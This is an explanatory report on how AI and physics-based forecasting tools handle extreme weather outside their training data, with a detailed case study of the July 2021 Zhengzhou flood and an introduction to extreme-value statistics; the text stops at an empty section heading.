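# AI decision support for extreme events beyond its training record

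## What does it mean for an event to exceed a model's data?

Emergency managers are the officials who decide on flood warnings, road closures, evacuations and the placement of rescue crews. They increasingly use the output of machine-learning systems. Some forecast the weather, while others forecast how high a river will rise or which districts will flood. Language models have also begun to summarise these forecasts and suggest actions. A decision-support tool is any model or software whose output a manager uses for these decisions.

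Developers build these tools from past data covering a particular period, region and set of variables. This data is the tool's training record. It is always finite, and the climate is changing. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. When an event lies outside the training record, a model still returns a forecast in the same format as on any other day, but that forecast may not deserve the same trust.

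### From observations to the decision

Golding (2022), in *Towards the "Perfect" Weather Warning*, describes warning as a pathway from observations through forecasts of the weather, the hazard, and its social and economic effects to warning messages and the protective decision. For a flood, observations feed a weather model, and its rainfall forecast feeds a river or urban flood model. Further software may turn the result into a map or a recommendation, and an emergency manager acts on it. Each step relies on different past data, so an event can fall within the data behind one step but outside the data behind the next.

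Raw observations are too patchy to train a global weather model. Forecasting centres therefore blend them with a short forecast from a physical model to make an analysis, a complete gridded estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. A reanalysis does the same for decades of past weather, using one unchanging system. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, the reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which gives hourly values back to 1940 on a grid of about 31 km.

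ERA5 is a reconstruction of past weather, and it can understate what happened. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, reports that the highest observed gust when Storm Egon crossed the English Channel in January 2017 was 40.6 metres per second, while ERA5 has 32.7. ERA6, its finer-grained successor, has 38.7, but ECMWF expects to publish the first years of that dataset only towards the end of 2027. A model trained on ERA5 has therefore learned from a weaker storm than the one that occurred. A later gust could exceed everything in the model's data for that coast without breaking any record at the local weather station.

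The weather model can be one of two types. A physics-based model, which meteorologists call numerical weather prediction, starts from the current analysis and steps the equations of atmospheric motion forward in time. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that these equations still apply when conditions pass a historical record. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes other limits of physics-based models, including finite resolution, systematic biases, and the simplified formulas used to represent convection, the rising air of showers and thunderstorms.

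A machine-learning model learns from examples how the atmosphere at one moment relates to the atmosphere some hours later. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the usual single-forecast version as

x̂(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, x̂ is a predicted state, Δt is a step of typically 6 to 12 hours, and f is a neural network that predicts the change over that step. Longer forecasts are made by feeding each output back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast at six-hour steps takes forty passes through the network. Developers train f to match the reanalysis as closely as possible, which constrains it only near the states in the reanalysis. Predicting values or combinations of values more extreme than any in the training record is extrapolation, and a close match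 to past data does not guarantee accuracy there.

Beucler and colleagues stress that AI weather models still depend on physics-based systems, which produce the reanalyses on which most of these models train and, in general, the analyses from which they start. ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, is typical. According to the model's public description, *aifs ens 2.0*, ECMWF trained it on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 and then adjusted it on analyses from 2018 to 2024. ECMWF put this version into operation on 12 May 2026.

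The next link turns rain into river flow. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a river model developed at ECMWF that predicts daily flow from five weather variables and 203 fixed attributes of each catchment, the land that drains to a given gauge. The model first trained on 18,588 catchments with reanalysis weather for 1980 to 2019. A second round of training used weather forecasts from 2016 to 2019, because forecasts contain errors that a reanalysis does not. Older river models represent the processes in the catchment explicitly, but they also depend on past data. Hydrologists calibrate their parameters against observed river flow and, where a river has no gauge, borrow parameters from "donor" catchments with similar geography and climate.

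Data for city streets are even scarcer, since flash floods often happen far from any gauge. Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, describe how Google used a language model to extract the times and places of past floods from news reports, then trained a forecasting model on the resulting list. Floods that no outlet reported are missing from that training record. Si, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI-Driven Digital Twins for Metropolitan Floods*, used simulated data for the Des Plaines river basin in greater Chicago. They ran a physics-based flood simulator for 114 storms from a rainfall archive covering 2002 to 2024 and trained a network to reproduce its output, which cut the time needed to produce a 96-hour forecast from about 55 minutes to 29 seconds. The network's training record is a set of simulated floods over one fixed terrain.

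Some designs add a language model to choose among forecasting tools and explain their output. *Community HydroAgent* (2026), which presents such a system for floods, cautions that general-purpose language models are not systematically trained on hydrological processes, forecast uncertainty or operational decision rules. The people who use forecasts also learn from past events. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) observes that events of recent decades strongly influence how well a society prepares, and that damage tends to be especially large after a long quiet period or when an event far exceeds earlier ones.

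### Single forecasts, ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A deterministic forecast is a single forecast with no stated uncertainty. Small errors in the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state grow with time, so several futures are usually plausible. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict their average. If half of the plausible futures bring a town 200 mm of rain and the other half bring none, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 100 mm, which occurs in none of them.

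An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same time, and each forecast is called a member. ECMWF (2025) described the first operational AIFS ENS as 51 forecasts with slight variations. If 10 of the 51 predict that a river will rise above its levee, the simplest estimate of the chance is about 20%.

The spread among ensemble members can represent chance in the weather itself or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Chance remains because even an excellent model cannot predict which of several futures will follow from a slightly uncertain starting state. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they do not make the atmosphere less chaotic. Beucler and colleagues connect the two kinds of uncertainty to different ways of making members. A random input to one network represents chance, while several separately trained networks can represent epistemic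 uncertainty. For an event outside the training record, members that all come from one network share its gaps, so they may agree closely and be wrong for the same reason.

Uncertainty can also be lost when one model's output feeds into another. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) argues that a single flood map doesn't show how confident the prediction is, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to evacuate a neighbourhood. Its model generates many possible floods from the same rainfall, but their spread doesn't include uncertainty about the rainfall itself, because the model runs on observed rain. For future work, the paper proposes generating several floods for each forecast in a rainfall ensemble, so 51 forecasts with 20 floods each would give 1,020 outcomes.

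### Four ways to exceed the data

An event most visibly exceeds a model's data when it breaks a local record. The rain over Henan province in July 2021, which flooded the city of Zhengzhou, broke China's national record for rainfall in a single hour. A record-breaking event is higher (or lower) than any value previously recorded at that place, often counting only values from the same calendar month. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set a separate threshold for every grid cell and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, so a mild January afternoon can break a record.

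New values also exceed old records by different margins. Van Velthoven and colleagues measure the margin for a high record as d = (x − r)/s, where x is the new value, r is the old record and s is the standard deviation of that month's highest value across years. If the old record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 °C, a reading of 43 °C gives d = 2. The number of records depends on the data set. Applying the same thresholds over land in 2022, they found 5,129 heat exceedances in ERA5 and 3,514 in the starting fields of ECMWF's operational forecasts.

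A value beyond everything in the training record worldwide is much rarer. For a model trained only on ERA5, a tropical cyclone with stronger winds than any storm in ERA5 would be such a case. The training data would then contain no example of equal strength from any region.

Familiar values can also combine in a new way. Hurricane Sandy reached the East Coast of the United States in 2012 after a westward turn that *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) calls unique. The paper studies "gray swans", which are plausible extreme events that nobody has observed. It found that small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, from 2022, sent it on a Sandy-like path in a weather model. An ordinary storm and an unfamiliar one may therefore begin almost alike. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) similarly distinguishes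 typhoons with extreme intensity from those with unusual paths, such as Khanun in 2023.

Finally, the weather may be familiar when the city or its defences have changed, as when a routine rainstorm arrives the week after a levee collapses. AIFL holds its 203 catchment attributes constant, including population density and the degree to which dams regulate the river. The Des Plaines network uses fixed values for elevation, slope and surface roughness. Unless someone updates those inputs, the collapse will not affect either model's forecast. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) includes a different built environment among the changes the next disaster may bring, along with a different river basin and a satellite sensor that was absent during development.

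Machine-learning researchers call an input or situation out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in the training data, even if none of its individual values is a record. This is a matter of degree. No two days of global weather match in every detail, so strictly speaking every forecast is for new conditions.

### Why extreme and unfamiliar are different things

How extreme an event is depends on how rare or severe it is at a given place. Hydrologists often express this as a return period, the inverse of the yearly probability, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. Whether an event is unfamiliar to an AI tool depends on that tool's training data. In the comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the training data for WeatherNext 2 ran through 2021, while those for GenCast-mini ended in 2018, so a 2020 heatwave falls within the training period of the first system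 but after that of the second.

A new local record may resemble conditions that a globally trained model has learned elsewhere, and an unfamiliar atmospheric state need not break a record, as Van Velthoven and colleagues observe. The rain that fell on Dubai in April 2024 was roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for that region. The same data contained dynamically similar storms from other regions, according to research that Messori and colleagues review. Translocation means predicting an event that is new to one region by using similar events learned from others. Researchers test for it by deleting events from the training data.

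A model's inputs can also differ from its training data when the weather is not unusual. ECMWF's AI model starts each forecast from an analysis produced by the centre's physics-based system. When ECMWF prepared a substantial update of that system, the new analyses had different statistics from those in the AI model's training record. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first version of the AI model made errors in near-surface temperature up to 20% larger when it started from the new analyses. The centre retrained the model on samples of these analyses and introduced both updates together.

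| | Situation resembles the training record | Situation is unlike the training record |
|---|---|---|
| **Event is not extreme** | Seasonal rain over a river with decades of gauge data | Moderate rain after a levee collapse; ordinary weather after a change in the input analysis |
| **Event is extreme** | Record rain in a desert city, with similar storms elsewhere in the data | A cyclone stronger than any in the data; a hurricane on a path that no earlier one took |

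Epistemic uncertainty is likely to be greater for unfamiliar events, but an event's place in this table does not determine whether a forecast will be right. A model can extrapolate successfully if the relationships it learned still hold, and it can fail on an extreme event with many precedents, for instance when a deterministic forecast averages away the peak. Measuring the errors requires comparing forecasts with outcomes.

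The table rules out one simple safeguard, an alarm that sounds whenever a forecast exceeds the local record. It would sound for the desert city, where the model may have good precedents, but not after the levee collapse. Can a tool detect that current or forecast conditions lie outside its training record, even when the weather is not extreme? If it can, what information should its out-of-record warning, the statement that reports this, give a manager who has a few hours to decide on an evacuation?

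## What happened in Zhengzhou in July 2021?

Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China, has more than 12 million people and an average yearly rainfall of 640.8 mm. On 20 July 2021 its national weather station recorded 624.1 mm in one day, including 201.9 mm between 16:00 and 17:00, an hourly record for mainland China. The floods left 398 people dead or missing in Henan, 380 of them in Zhengzhou. These figures come from investigators appointed by the State Council, China's central government, who explained their findings in Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022).

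Forecasts badly underestimated the rain, so a statement about their limits might have been useful. But the city's weather bureau issued its highest alert on the night of 19 July, and most of the city still went to work the next morning. The flood is therefore a hard test for the idea of an out-of-record warning.

### The storm and the records it broke

The storm began over northern Henan on 17 July, moved south to Zhengzhou on 19 and 20 July, and then returned north. Typhoon In-Fa, still nearly 1,000 km from China, and a large area of high pressure steered moist air inland from the sea, according to an analyst in Xinmin Weekly (2021). The Taihang and Funiu mountains forced the air upwards, which concentrated the rain. *A Review of Research on the Record-Breaking Precipitation Event in Henan Province* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that three storm cells merged on 20 July and the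 merged storm stayed over Zhengzhou for more than two hours.

How far the event exceeded past data depends on the dataset. Zhengzhou's station has records from 1951, and its highest daily rainfall before the flood was 189.4 mm, in July 1978. The 2021 figure was more than three times as high. City meteorologists estimated the return period at over 1,000 years, based on only 70 years of data.

Zhengzhou's hourly rainfall only slightly exceeded the previous national record. *IAHR comments on 2021.7.20 flood in Zhengzhou, China* (Lee, Cheng and Li, 2021) gives 199 mm as the hourly rainfall in an August 1975 storm at Zhumadian, also in Henan. That storm's daily total was 1,063 mm, well above Zhengzhou's. A tool built only on Zhengzhou's data would have had no comparable storm to learn from, but detailed data on the 1975 storm would have given it a precedent from the same province.

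The large-scale weather pattern was also unusual but not new. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a classification of summer days over North China from 1979 to 2021, in which 1.6% of days had the pattern of 19 to 21 July, or about 60 days if summer means June to August. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Uncertainties and error growth in forecasting the record-breaking rainfall in Zhengzhou* that the rotation of the lower atmosphere and the total water vapour in the air differed markedly from those in the area's earlier torrential storms. A detector of unfamiliar weather could therefore have classed the event as familiar or unfamiliar, depending on the variables it compared.

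### What the forecasts predicted

On the morning of 20 July, the national forecast gave a maximum of 150 mm of rain in 24 hours, less than a quarter of what fell at Zhengzhou's station. The forecast maximum was also below the station's previous record, so the figure alone gave no sign of an unprecedented event.

Global models did little better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues examined 12 global ensembles that started at 08:00 on 19 July, the day before the flood. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that all 12 underestimated the region's average rainfall. The four best, from Australia, India, the United Kingdom and South Korea, predicted a mean maximum of 186.9 mm.

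China's regional model, with a grid spacing of 3 km, came closer. Its run from 08:00 on 19 July predicted a maximum of 314.8 mm near the mountains. The run from 20:00 that evening predicted more than 400 mm within 20 km of Zhengzhou's station, although it placed the heaviest hour a few hours too early. Forecasters did not use this later run in the national forecast they issued the next morning.

*Complex terrain causes global model prediction biases of 21.7 Zhengzhou extreme precipitation* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts for a shorter period, the 12 hours from 08:00 to 20:00 on 20 July.

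| Forecast | Period | Highest total predicted | Highest total observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national forecast, morning of 20 July | 24 hours | 150 mm | 624 mm |
| Mean of the four best global ensembles | 24 hours to 20:00, 20 July | 186.9 mm | 505.5 mm |
| China's regional model, started 08:00, 19 July | 24 hours to 20:00, 20 July | 314.8 mm | 505.5 mm |
| China's regional model, started 20:00, 19 July | 24 hours to 20:00, 20 July | More than 400 mm | 505.5 mm |
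| ECMWF's global model | 12 hours to 20:00, 20 July | 120 mm | 548 mm |
| The US global model | 12 hours to 20:00, 20 July | 110 mm | 548 mm |

The observed maximum of 505.5 mm is lower than the 12-hour figure because it comes from gridded data, which smooths the peaks that individual gauges record.

Published figures for the maximum daily rainfall predicted by ECMWF differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues give 100 to 200 mm, over mountains 200 km northwest of the city. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and skill of convection-permitting ensemble forecast systems*, give 317 mm, citing earlier work by Shi and colleagues. The figure of 120 mm is lower because it covers only 12 hours, but that does not explain the gap between the two daily figures. Neither daily figure comes with a start time or an exact 24-hour window, so they may cover different periods or come from different runs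 of the model. Successive runs of one model can differ widely, as those of China's regional model did. It is also possible that "100 to 200 mm" is a colour band on a map rather than the value at the wettest point. Nobody has established which explanation is right. On either figure, the predicted maximum was far too low and lay northwest of the city.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether high-resolution ensembles could have captured the event. After the flood, they ran two with a grid spacing of 4 km, fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly. One had 30 members and started from a US global ensemble at 20:00 on 19 July. The other had 20 members and started from ERA5, which forecasters would not have had in real time. None of the 50 members reached the observed hourly peak of 201.9 mm, so the estimated probability of that much rain in an hour was zero. Most members also misplaced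 the heaviest rain by tens to hundreds of kilometres.

Even at a threshold of 25 mm an hour, this point-by-point estimate had almost no skill. Zhu and colleagues improved it by counting a member toward the probability if at least 20 grid points within about 48 km exceeded the threshold. This allows for rain forecast in slightly the wrong place, and it raised the probabilities around Zhengzhou, but it cannot recover a peak that no member contains.

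Zhang, Yu and colleagues ran four 40-member ensembles with very small differences between the members' starting states. The differences were a tenth of the uncertainty in current analyses in one ensemble and a hundredth in another. The smaller differences did not make the rainfall forecasts noticeably more certain, and the researchers conclude that the event was intrinsically hard to predict, even with better models or measurements.

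Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found an error that modellers could reduce. Mountains too small for a global model's grid still slow the wind, and models represent this drag with a simplified formula. With the drag switched on, their 15 km model produced a maximum of 604.8 mm of rain in 12 hours, centred about 80 km west of the city. With the drag halved, the maximum fell to 368.4 mm and the rain shifted northwest, the same direction as the error in the operational forecasts.

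The two results are compatible. A model that represents mountains poorly can forecast far too little rain over a whole region, while chance in the weather limits how precisely any model can locate the heaviest rain. The evidence comes from one storm, and Wei and colleagues chose their experiment knowing the outcome. Still, their result suggests that a better model could have forecast a disaster near Zhengzhou without identifying which districts would flood.

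The poor forecast also affected satellite observations. China's FY-4B satellite can photograph a chosen region every minute, but on 20 July it kept photographing another typhoon, Cempaka, instead of Zhengzhou, because no forecast had indicated record rain in the city. By the time the satellite turned to Henan the next day, the main rain had moved north.

All of these models were physics-based. A fair AI reforecast (a forecast of a past event, made afterwards) would need a weather model whose training data end before July 2021. GenCast-mini qualifies because it was trained on data to 2018, but ECMWF's current AI ensemble was trained on data that include the flood.

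Even a suitable model would have learned to reproduce ERA5, which represents this kind of storm poorly. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that ERA5's rainfall was at least 200 mm too low at the observed centre. During the record hour, ERA5 also placed the small low-pressure system, which helped organise the storm, 200 km too far north. A forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would therefore have missed the rain that fell on Zhengzhou, so researchers who replay the event need to score their models against rain gauges.

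### What the city did with the warnings

According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the Henan and Zhengzhou weather offices predicted extreme rain several days ahead and issued warnings for a vast area, but the centres they predicted were several hundred kilometres off. The city's weather bureau said afterwards that forecasters can often identify the area at risk from local storms but not the exact spot.

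A red alert, China's highest rainstorm warning, means that rain will continue for the next three hours and the total will exceed 100 mm (Tao and Han, 2022, *Emergency Response, Influence and Lessons in the 2021 Compound Disaster in Henan*). The provincial weather service issued 11 red alerts between the evening of 19 July and the early hours of 21 July, six of them before the record hour began. The city's bureau had issued five by just after 16:00 on 20 July.

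A red alert did not oblige anyone to act. The weather bureau suggested that the city suspend gatherings, schools and businesses, measures Chinese officials call the Three Suspensions. Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Flood Teaches Us* (2021) explains that only a government department, usually the local flood-control task force, could order them. No such order came in Zhengzhou. Dialogue Earth's *Improving China’s extreme weather response* adds that the city recommended staggered commuting only after most people had arrived at work.

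The city had a separate scale for its own flood response, from level IV, the lowest, to level I, the highest. Zhengzhou Daily's *郑州全力以赴应对罕见特大暴雨汛情* (2021) printed the notices that raised the response level. Caixin's *How Historic Rainfall Overwhelmed Zhengzhou* (2021) and Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*, which summarises the investigation, give details of the underground flooding.

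| Local time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 21:50 | The provincial weather service issues its first red alert | Tao and Han |
| 20 July, 11:00 | The city raises its flood response from level IV to level II | Zhengzhou Daily |
| 13:00–15:00 | More than 90% of the deaths and disappearances in the hill districts occur | Zhengzhou Daily |
| 16:00–17:00 | 201.9 mm of rain falls at Zhengzhou's station | Zhengzhou Daily |
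| 16:01 | The city's weather bureau issues its fifth red alert | Zhengzhou Daily |
| 16:16 | The Jingguang North Road tunnel closes, with water already pouring in | Sixth Tone |
| 16:30 | The city raises its response to level I | Zhengzhou Daily |
| About 17:30 | Most of the tunnel is under water | Sixth Tone |
| About 18:00 | Water breaks through barriers at a metro depot, and the network stops ten minutes later | Caixin |
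| 21 July, 03:00 | The province raises its response to level I | Tao and Han |

The starting time of Zhengzhou's Level I flood emergency response is uncertain. The investigators and the city's newspaper give 16:30, but a copy of the notice in Huanqiu's *郑州防汛应急响应,升至I级!* gives 17:00.

The fourteen deaths in the metro and six in the road tunnel drew the most public attention, but most of the victims were elsewhere. The investigators counted 251 dead or missing in four smaller cities that Zhengzhou administers in the hills to its west. Flash floods there rushed down channels that silt, buildings and road embankments had narrowed. More than 90% of these people died or disappeared between 13:00 and 15:00, so roughly six in ten of all the victims in Zhengzhou were lost before the hour of record rainfall began. A warning would have had to lead to action by late morning to save them.

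### What the investigators blamed

The investigators called the flood a natural disaster on a scale far beyond the city's defences. On 20 July the average rainfall across the urban area was 1.6 to 2.5 times what its drainage districts were designed to handle. *Managing Extreme Rainfall and Flooding Events* (2023), a case study of the flood, reports that Zhengzhou was aiming for a drainage standard of 199 mm in 24 hours by 2030.

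The investigators also blamed the city's leaders. Senior officials had assumed that rain in northern China would not be very heavy and that the main danger lay in the Yellow River and the reservoirs. They did little on 17 and 18 July, when there was still time to prepare. On 20 July they rushed to individual trouble spots, and no senior official stayed at the command centre to monitor the whole city. The investigators found that the flood response had little connection to the forecasts and that the city used routine measures against an exceptional storm.

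Some failures had nothing to do with information. Four separate headquarters shared responsibility for floods and related hazards. The metro company had broken the rules by changing the depot's design and had poorly supervised construction of the depot's flood wall. Only 32% of the money invested in "sponge city" projects, which are meant to help a city absorb rain, went to work related to that purpose. Officials also concealed 139 deaths and disappearances at various stages.

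China's State Council classed the metro and tunnel disasters as liability accidents, meaning people were responsible for them. *90 Henan officials punished over flood* (Hou, 2022) reports the finding that better conduct by local government could have prevented some deaths, especially in the metro and the tunnel.

Almost all the evidence about decisions inside the city government comes from official sources. The 2023 case study cautions that such sources can be biased, and its researchers were unable to interview the people involved in Zhengzhou. The account is most reliable on the times of alerts and orders, which officials published as they issued them, and less reliable on what the city's leaders believed.

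### An alert scale with no level above the highest

A red alert has a minimum rainfall threshold but no upper limit, so it applies equally to a forecast of 110 mm in three hours and one of 400 mm. In the hour from 16:00, twice the threshold amount fell in a third of the time. Red was the highest level, so the bureau could only repeat the alert, and its fifth red alert had the same formal meaning as its first.

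Light rain overnight may have made the repeated warnings less persuasive. The city's newspaper gives 552.5 mm for the 24 hours to 20:00 on 20 July, and Wei and colleagues give 548.1 mm for the last 12 of those hours. If both figures refer to Zhengzhou's main station, as seems likely, only about 4 mm fell there between 20:00 on 19 July and 08:00 on 20 July. The first red alert, issued during that period, forecast 100 mm in three hours. Other parts of the municipality had heavy rain, but many people in the centre would have seen a top-level alert followed by an ordinary wet night. A civil servant told Caixin that she had taken the weather for "just another rainy season that was slightly more severe."

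Adding a colour above red would not solve the problem, because the new level would also have a minimum and no maximum. People might also begin to treat red as the second-worst case. A red alert could instead come with an out-of-record warning to officials that past experience, including the forecast's usual accuracy, is no longer a reliable guide to how bad the day could become.

### Could an out-of-record warning have changed the outcome?

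Whether the tool would have given such a warning depends on how it worked. If it had simply compared the national forecast with the station's record, it would have given none, because the forecast of 150 mm was below the record of 189.4 mm. Both runs of the regional model exceeded the record, although a regional maximum is not strictly comparable with a single station's record.

Observations gave a clearer signal. Huanqiu reported on 20 July that five national weather stations had broken their daily rainfall records on 19 July, including those in Xinmi and Dengfeng, two of the four hill cities where many people died the next afternoon. A tool that monitored rain gauges could have issued a warning before those deaths. It would have shown that the rain exceeded local records, but it would still have needed a separate check of whether the forecasting models had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

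The best argument that the warning would have helped is that officials were misled by their experience of northern rain. A red alert was consistent with that experience, since 100 mm in three hours is heavy but imaginable. A statement that nearby stations had just exceeded every value in their records would have contradicted it. The warning could also have changed how officials read the forecast of 150 mm, which could look manageable because it was below the 199 mm that the city wanted its drains to handle. If they had been told explicitly that the forecast had no comparable past cases behind it, they would have found it harder to treat 150 mm as an upper limit.

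A sign that the situation was unfamiliar might have helped forecasters more than the mayor. It would have given them a reason to look again at the regional model run that showed more than 400 mm of rain near Zhengzhou, or to point the satellite at the city. Both were available, and forecasters could have used either without a government order.

There are strong reasons to doubt that a better forecast would have helped, however. The red alert already advised closing schools and businesses, which would have kept many people off the roads and out of the metro. Officials could have followed that advice without knowing that the rain would break a national record. A better forecast also would not have strengthened the metro's flood wall or widened the channels in the hills. According to a newspaper report that Caixin cites, the metro company needed the city's approval to formally suspend the network,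 so even a well-informed operator might have waited.

An out-of-record warning for northern and central Henan would not have solved the problem of location either. It would have covered tens of millions of people, and the models disagreed about where the worst rain would fall. Closing everything across such an area is expensive. An emergency official from Guangdong described the response to a red alert to Caixin as "a question about balance between safety and costs." That balance depends heavily on how often the new warning would be false, which we cannot estimate from a single flood.

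On this evidence, warning the city's leaders that the storm was outside the record would probably have changed little under the rules of 2021. They had enough information to close the tunnel and the schools, but no rule required them to. The investigators recommended setting numerical thresholds for starting an emergency response and making the Three Suspensions compulsory where the rules call for them.

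Practice has since moved in that direction. *China's Zhengzhou Issues Red Rainstorm Warning, Hikes Emergency Flood Response Status* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) reports that a red alert in August 2025 required a citywide shutdown. Trial guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport, *城市轨道交通运营防汛防台风指南*, tell metro operators to decide in advance which entrances, stations and lines to close at each alert level. They also give front-line staff more power to make decisions in an emergency.

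Once a red alert closes the city automatically, a warning that a storm is outside the record can help officials make decisions beyond the standard plan, such as whether to evacuate villages outside the mapped flood zones or treat a reservoir as unsafe while its water is still below the design level. For those decisions, they need an estimate of how much more rain could fall, including amounts that no local gauge has ever recorded.

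## What can statistics say about events larger than any on record?

Ranking a city's past storms gives no estimate of how often a storm larger than all of them would occur. In 70 years of yearly maxima, the largest value has an estimated return period of roughly 70 years, the longest that ranking can give. *Effects of sample size on estimation of rainfall extremes at high temperatures* adds that ranking small samples underestimates the rarest rainfall amounts. To estimate larger events, statisticians fit a curve to past extremes and extend it beyond the last observation. Extreme-value theory gives a mathematical reason for the curve's form. The observations determine the middle of the curve fairly well, but the far end, which covers the disasters, is much less certain.

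### Yearly maxima and values above a threshold

The most common method keeps only the largest value from each year, such as the rain in its wettest hour. Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, set out the theorem behind it. As the number of observations in each block of time grows, the distribution of the blocks' maxima can settle into only one family of curves, whatever the distribution of the individual observations. The central limit theorem is a similar result for averages, which tend towards a bell curve. For maxima, the family is the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

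G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

G(x) is the probability that a year's maximum is no higher than x. The location μ positions the curve, so raising it by 10 mm adds 10 mm to every return level. The scale σ determines how much the maxima vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls how quickly the probability of exceeding x falls as x becomes very large.

When the shape ξ is zero, the formula becomes G(x) = exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}, the Gumbel distribution, and the probability of larger values falls exponentially. A positive shape gives a heavy tail, in which the probability falls more slowly, so huge values are much more likely. A negative shape gives an upper bound at μ − σ/ξ, above which the probability is zero. In a 500-year climate simulation, Patel and Schneider found negative shapes for temperature in all regions and shapes slightly above zero for rainfall over much of the planet.

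Two formulas turn the curve into the figures that engineers use. The return period of an amount x, in years, is

R(x) = 1/[1 − G(x)]

The return level for T years is the amount that a year's maximum has a 1-in-T chance of exceeding:

z(T) = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

Over 30 years, the chance of exceeding the 100-year level at least once is 26%.

A year can contain several extreme hours, and the method of yearly maxima discards all but one. The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold u. If the threshold is high enough, the amounts above it approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

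H(x) = 1 − [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ*]^(−1/ξ)

H(x) is the probability that a value already above u is no higher than x. The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution, and the new scale is σ* = σ + ξ(u − μ). With an average of λ exceedances a year, the return level is

z(T) = u + (σ*/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1]

A low threshold lets in ordinary rain that does not follow the curve, while a high one leaves few values to fit. One storm can also produce several hours above the threshold, so analysts have to group those hours and count them as one event. Patel and Schneider compared the two methods on nearly 13,000 years of simulated daily rain and got almost identical return levels for return periods longer than about six years. For rare events, the choice of method matters much less than the value of the shape parameter.

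### A worked example

Suppose that a city's yearly maximum hourly rainfall has a location of 40 mm and a scale of 12 mm. These parameters are invented, not fitted to Zhengzhou's data, but they can illustrate what a fit would imply about an hour like the one there in July 2021, when 201.9 mm fell. At a shape of 0.1, the square bracket in the GEV formula is 1 + 0.1 × (201.9 − 40)/12, or 2.35. Raising this to the power −10 gives a yearly probability of about 0.0002 and a return period of about 5,100 years.

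| Shape | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | Return period of 201.9 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 64 mm | 84 mm | 100 mm | None: the upper bound is 160 mm |
| 0 | 67 mm | 95 mm | 123 mm | About 720,000 years |
| 0.1 | 70 mm | 110 mm | 159 mm | About 5,100 years |
| 0.2 | 74 mm | 131 mm | 219 mm | About 690 years |

At a shape of 0.1 and a threshold of 60 mm, σ* is 14 mm and the city has about 21 exceedances a century, so the threshold method also gives a 100-year level of 110 mm.

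Changing the shape from 0 to 0.2 changes the 10-year level by only 7 mm, but it changes the return period of the extreme hour a thousandfold. A few decades of data consist almost entirely of values for which the curves nearly coincide. For example, the probability that the year's wettest hour exceeds 80 mm in exactly two of 30 years is 20% at a shape of 0, 27% at 0.1 and 28% at 0.2, so observing two such years is only weak evidence for one shape over another.

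Patel and Schneider measured the problem by cutting their long simulation into short records and fitting each one separately. The fitted shape parameters differed from the true value by as much as about 0.25, more than the difference between 0 and 0.2. At one latitude, the middle half of the estimates of the 1,000-year daily rainfall spanned 28.6 mm with 10-year records, 12.8 mm with 30-year records and 6.8 mm with 100-year records. Even with a 50-year record, an estimated return level could be about 20% too high or too low.

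Some of this error is systematic. When the true curve has an upper bound, a short record rarely contains a value close to it, so the fitted bound tends to be too low. In the simulations, this affected temperature most, and even 30 years of data were often too few. Heavy-tailed rainfall can produce the opposite error, because one exceptional storm in a short record makes the tail look heavier than it is.

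A single storm can also change an official estimate. In 2018, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, updated its rainfall figures for Texas to include Hurricane Harvey. The 100-year rainfall for 24 hours around Houston rose by more than 3 inches (76 mm), to a level comparable with the 500-year storm on earlier maps (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*).

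Even a long rainfall series may contain few storms relevant to the next record. Fischer, Bador and colleagues (2025), in *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate*, consider a place where some extreme rain comes from weather fronts and some from convective storms, whose rainfall distribution has a heavier tail. In the long run, the convective storms set nearly all the records. If they produced one in ten yearly maxima, 70 years of data would contain only about seven relevant values.

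### How often records should fall

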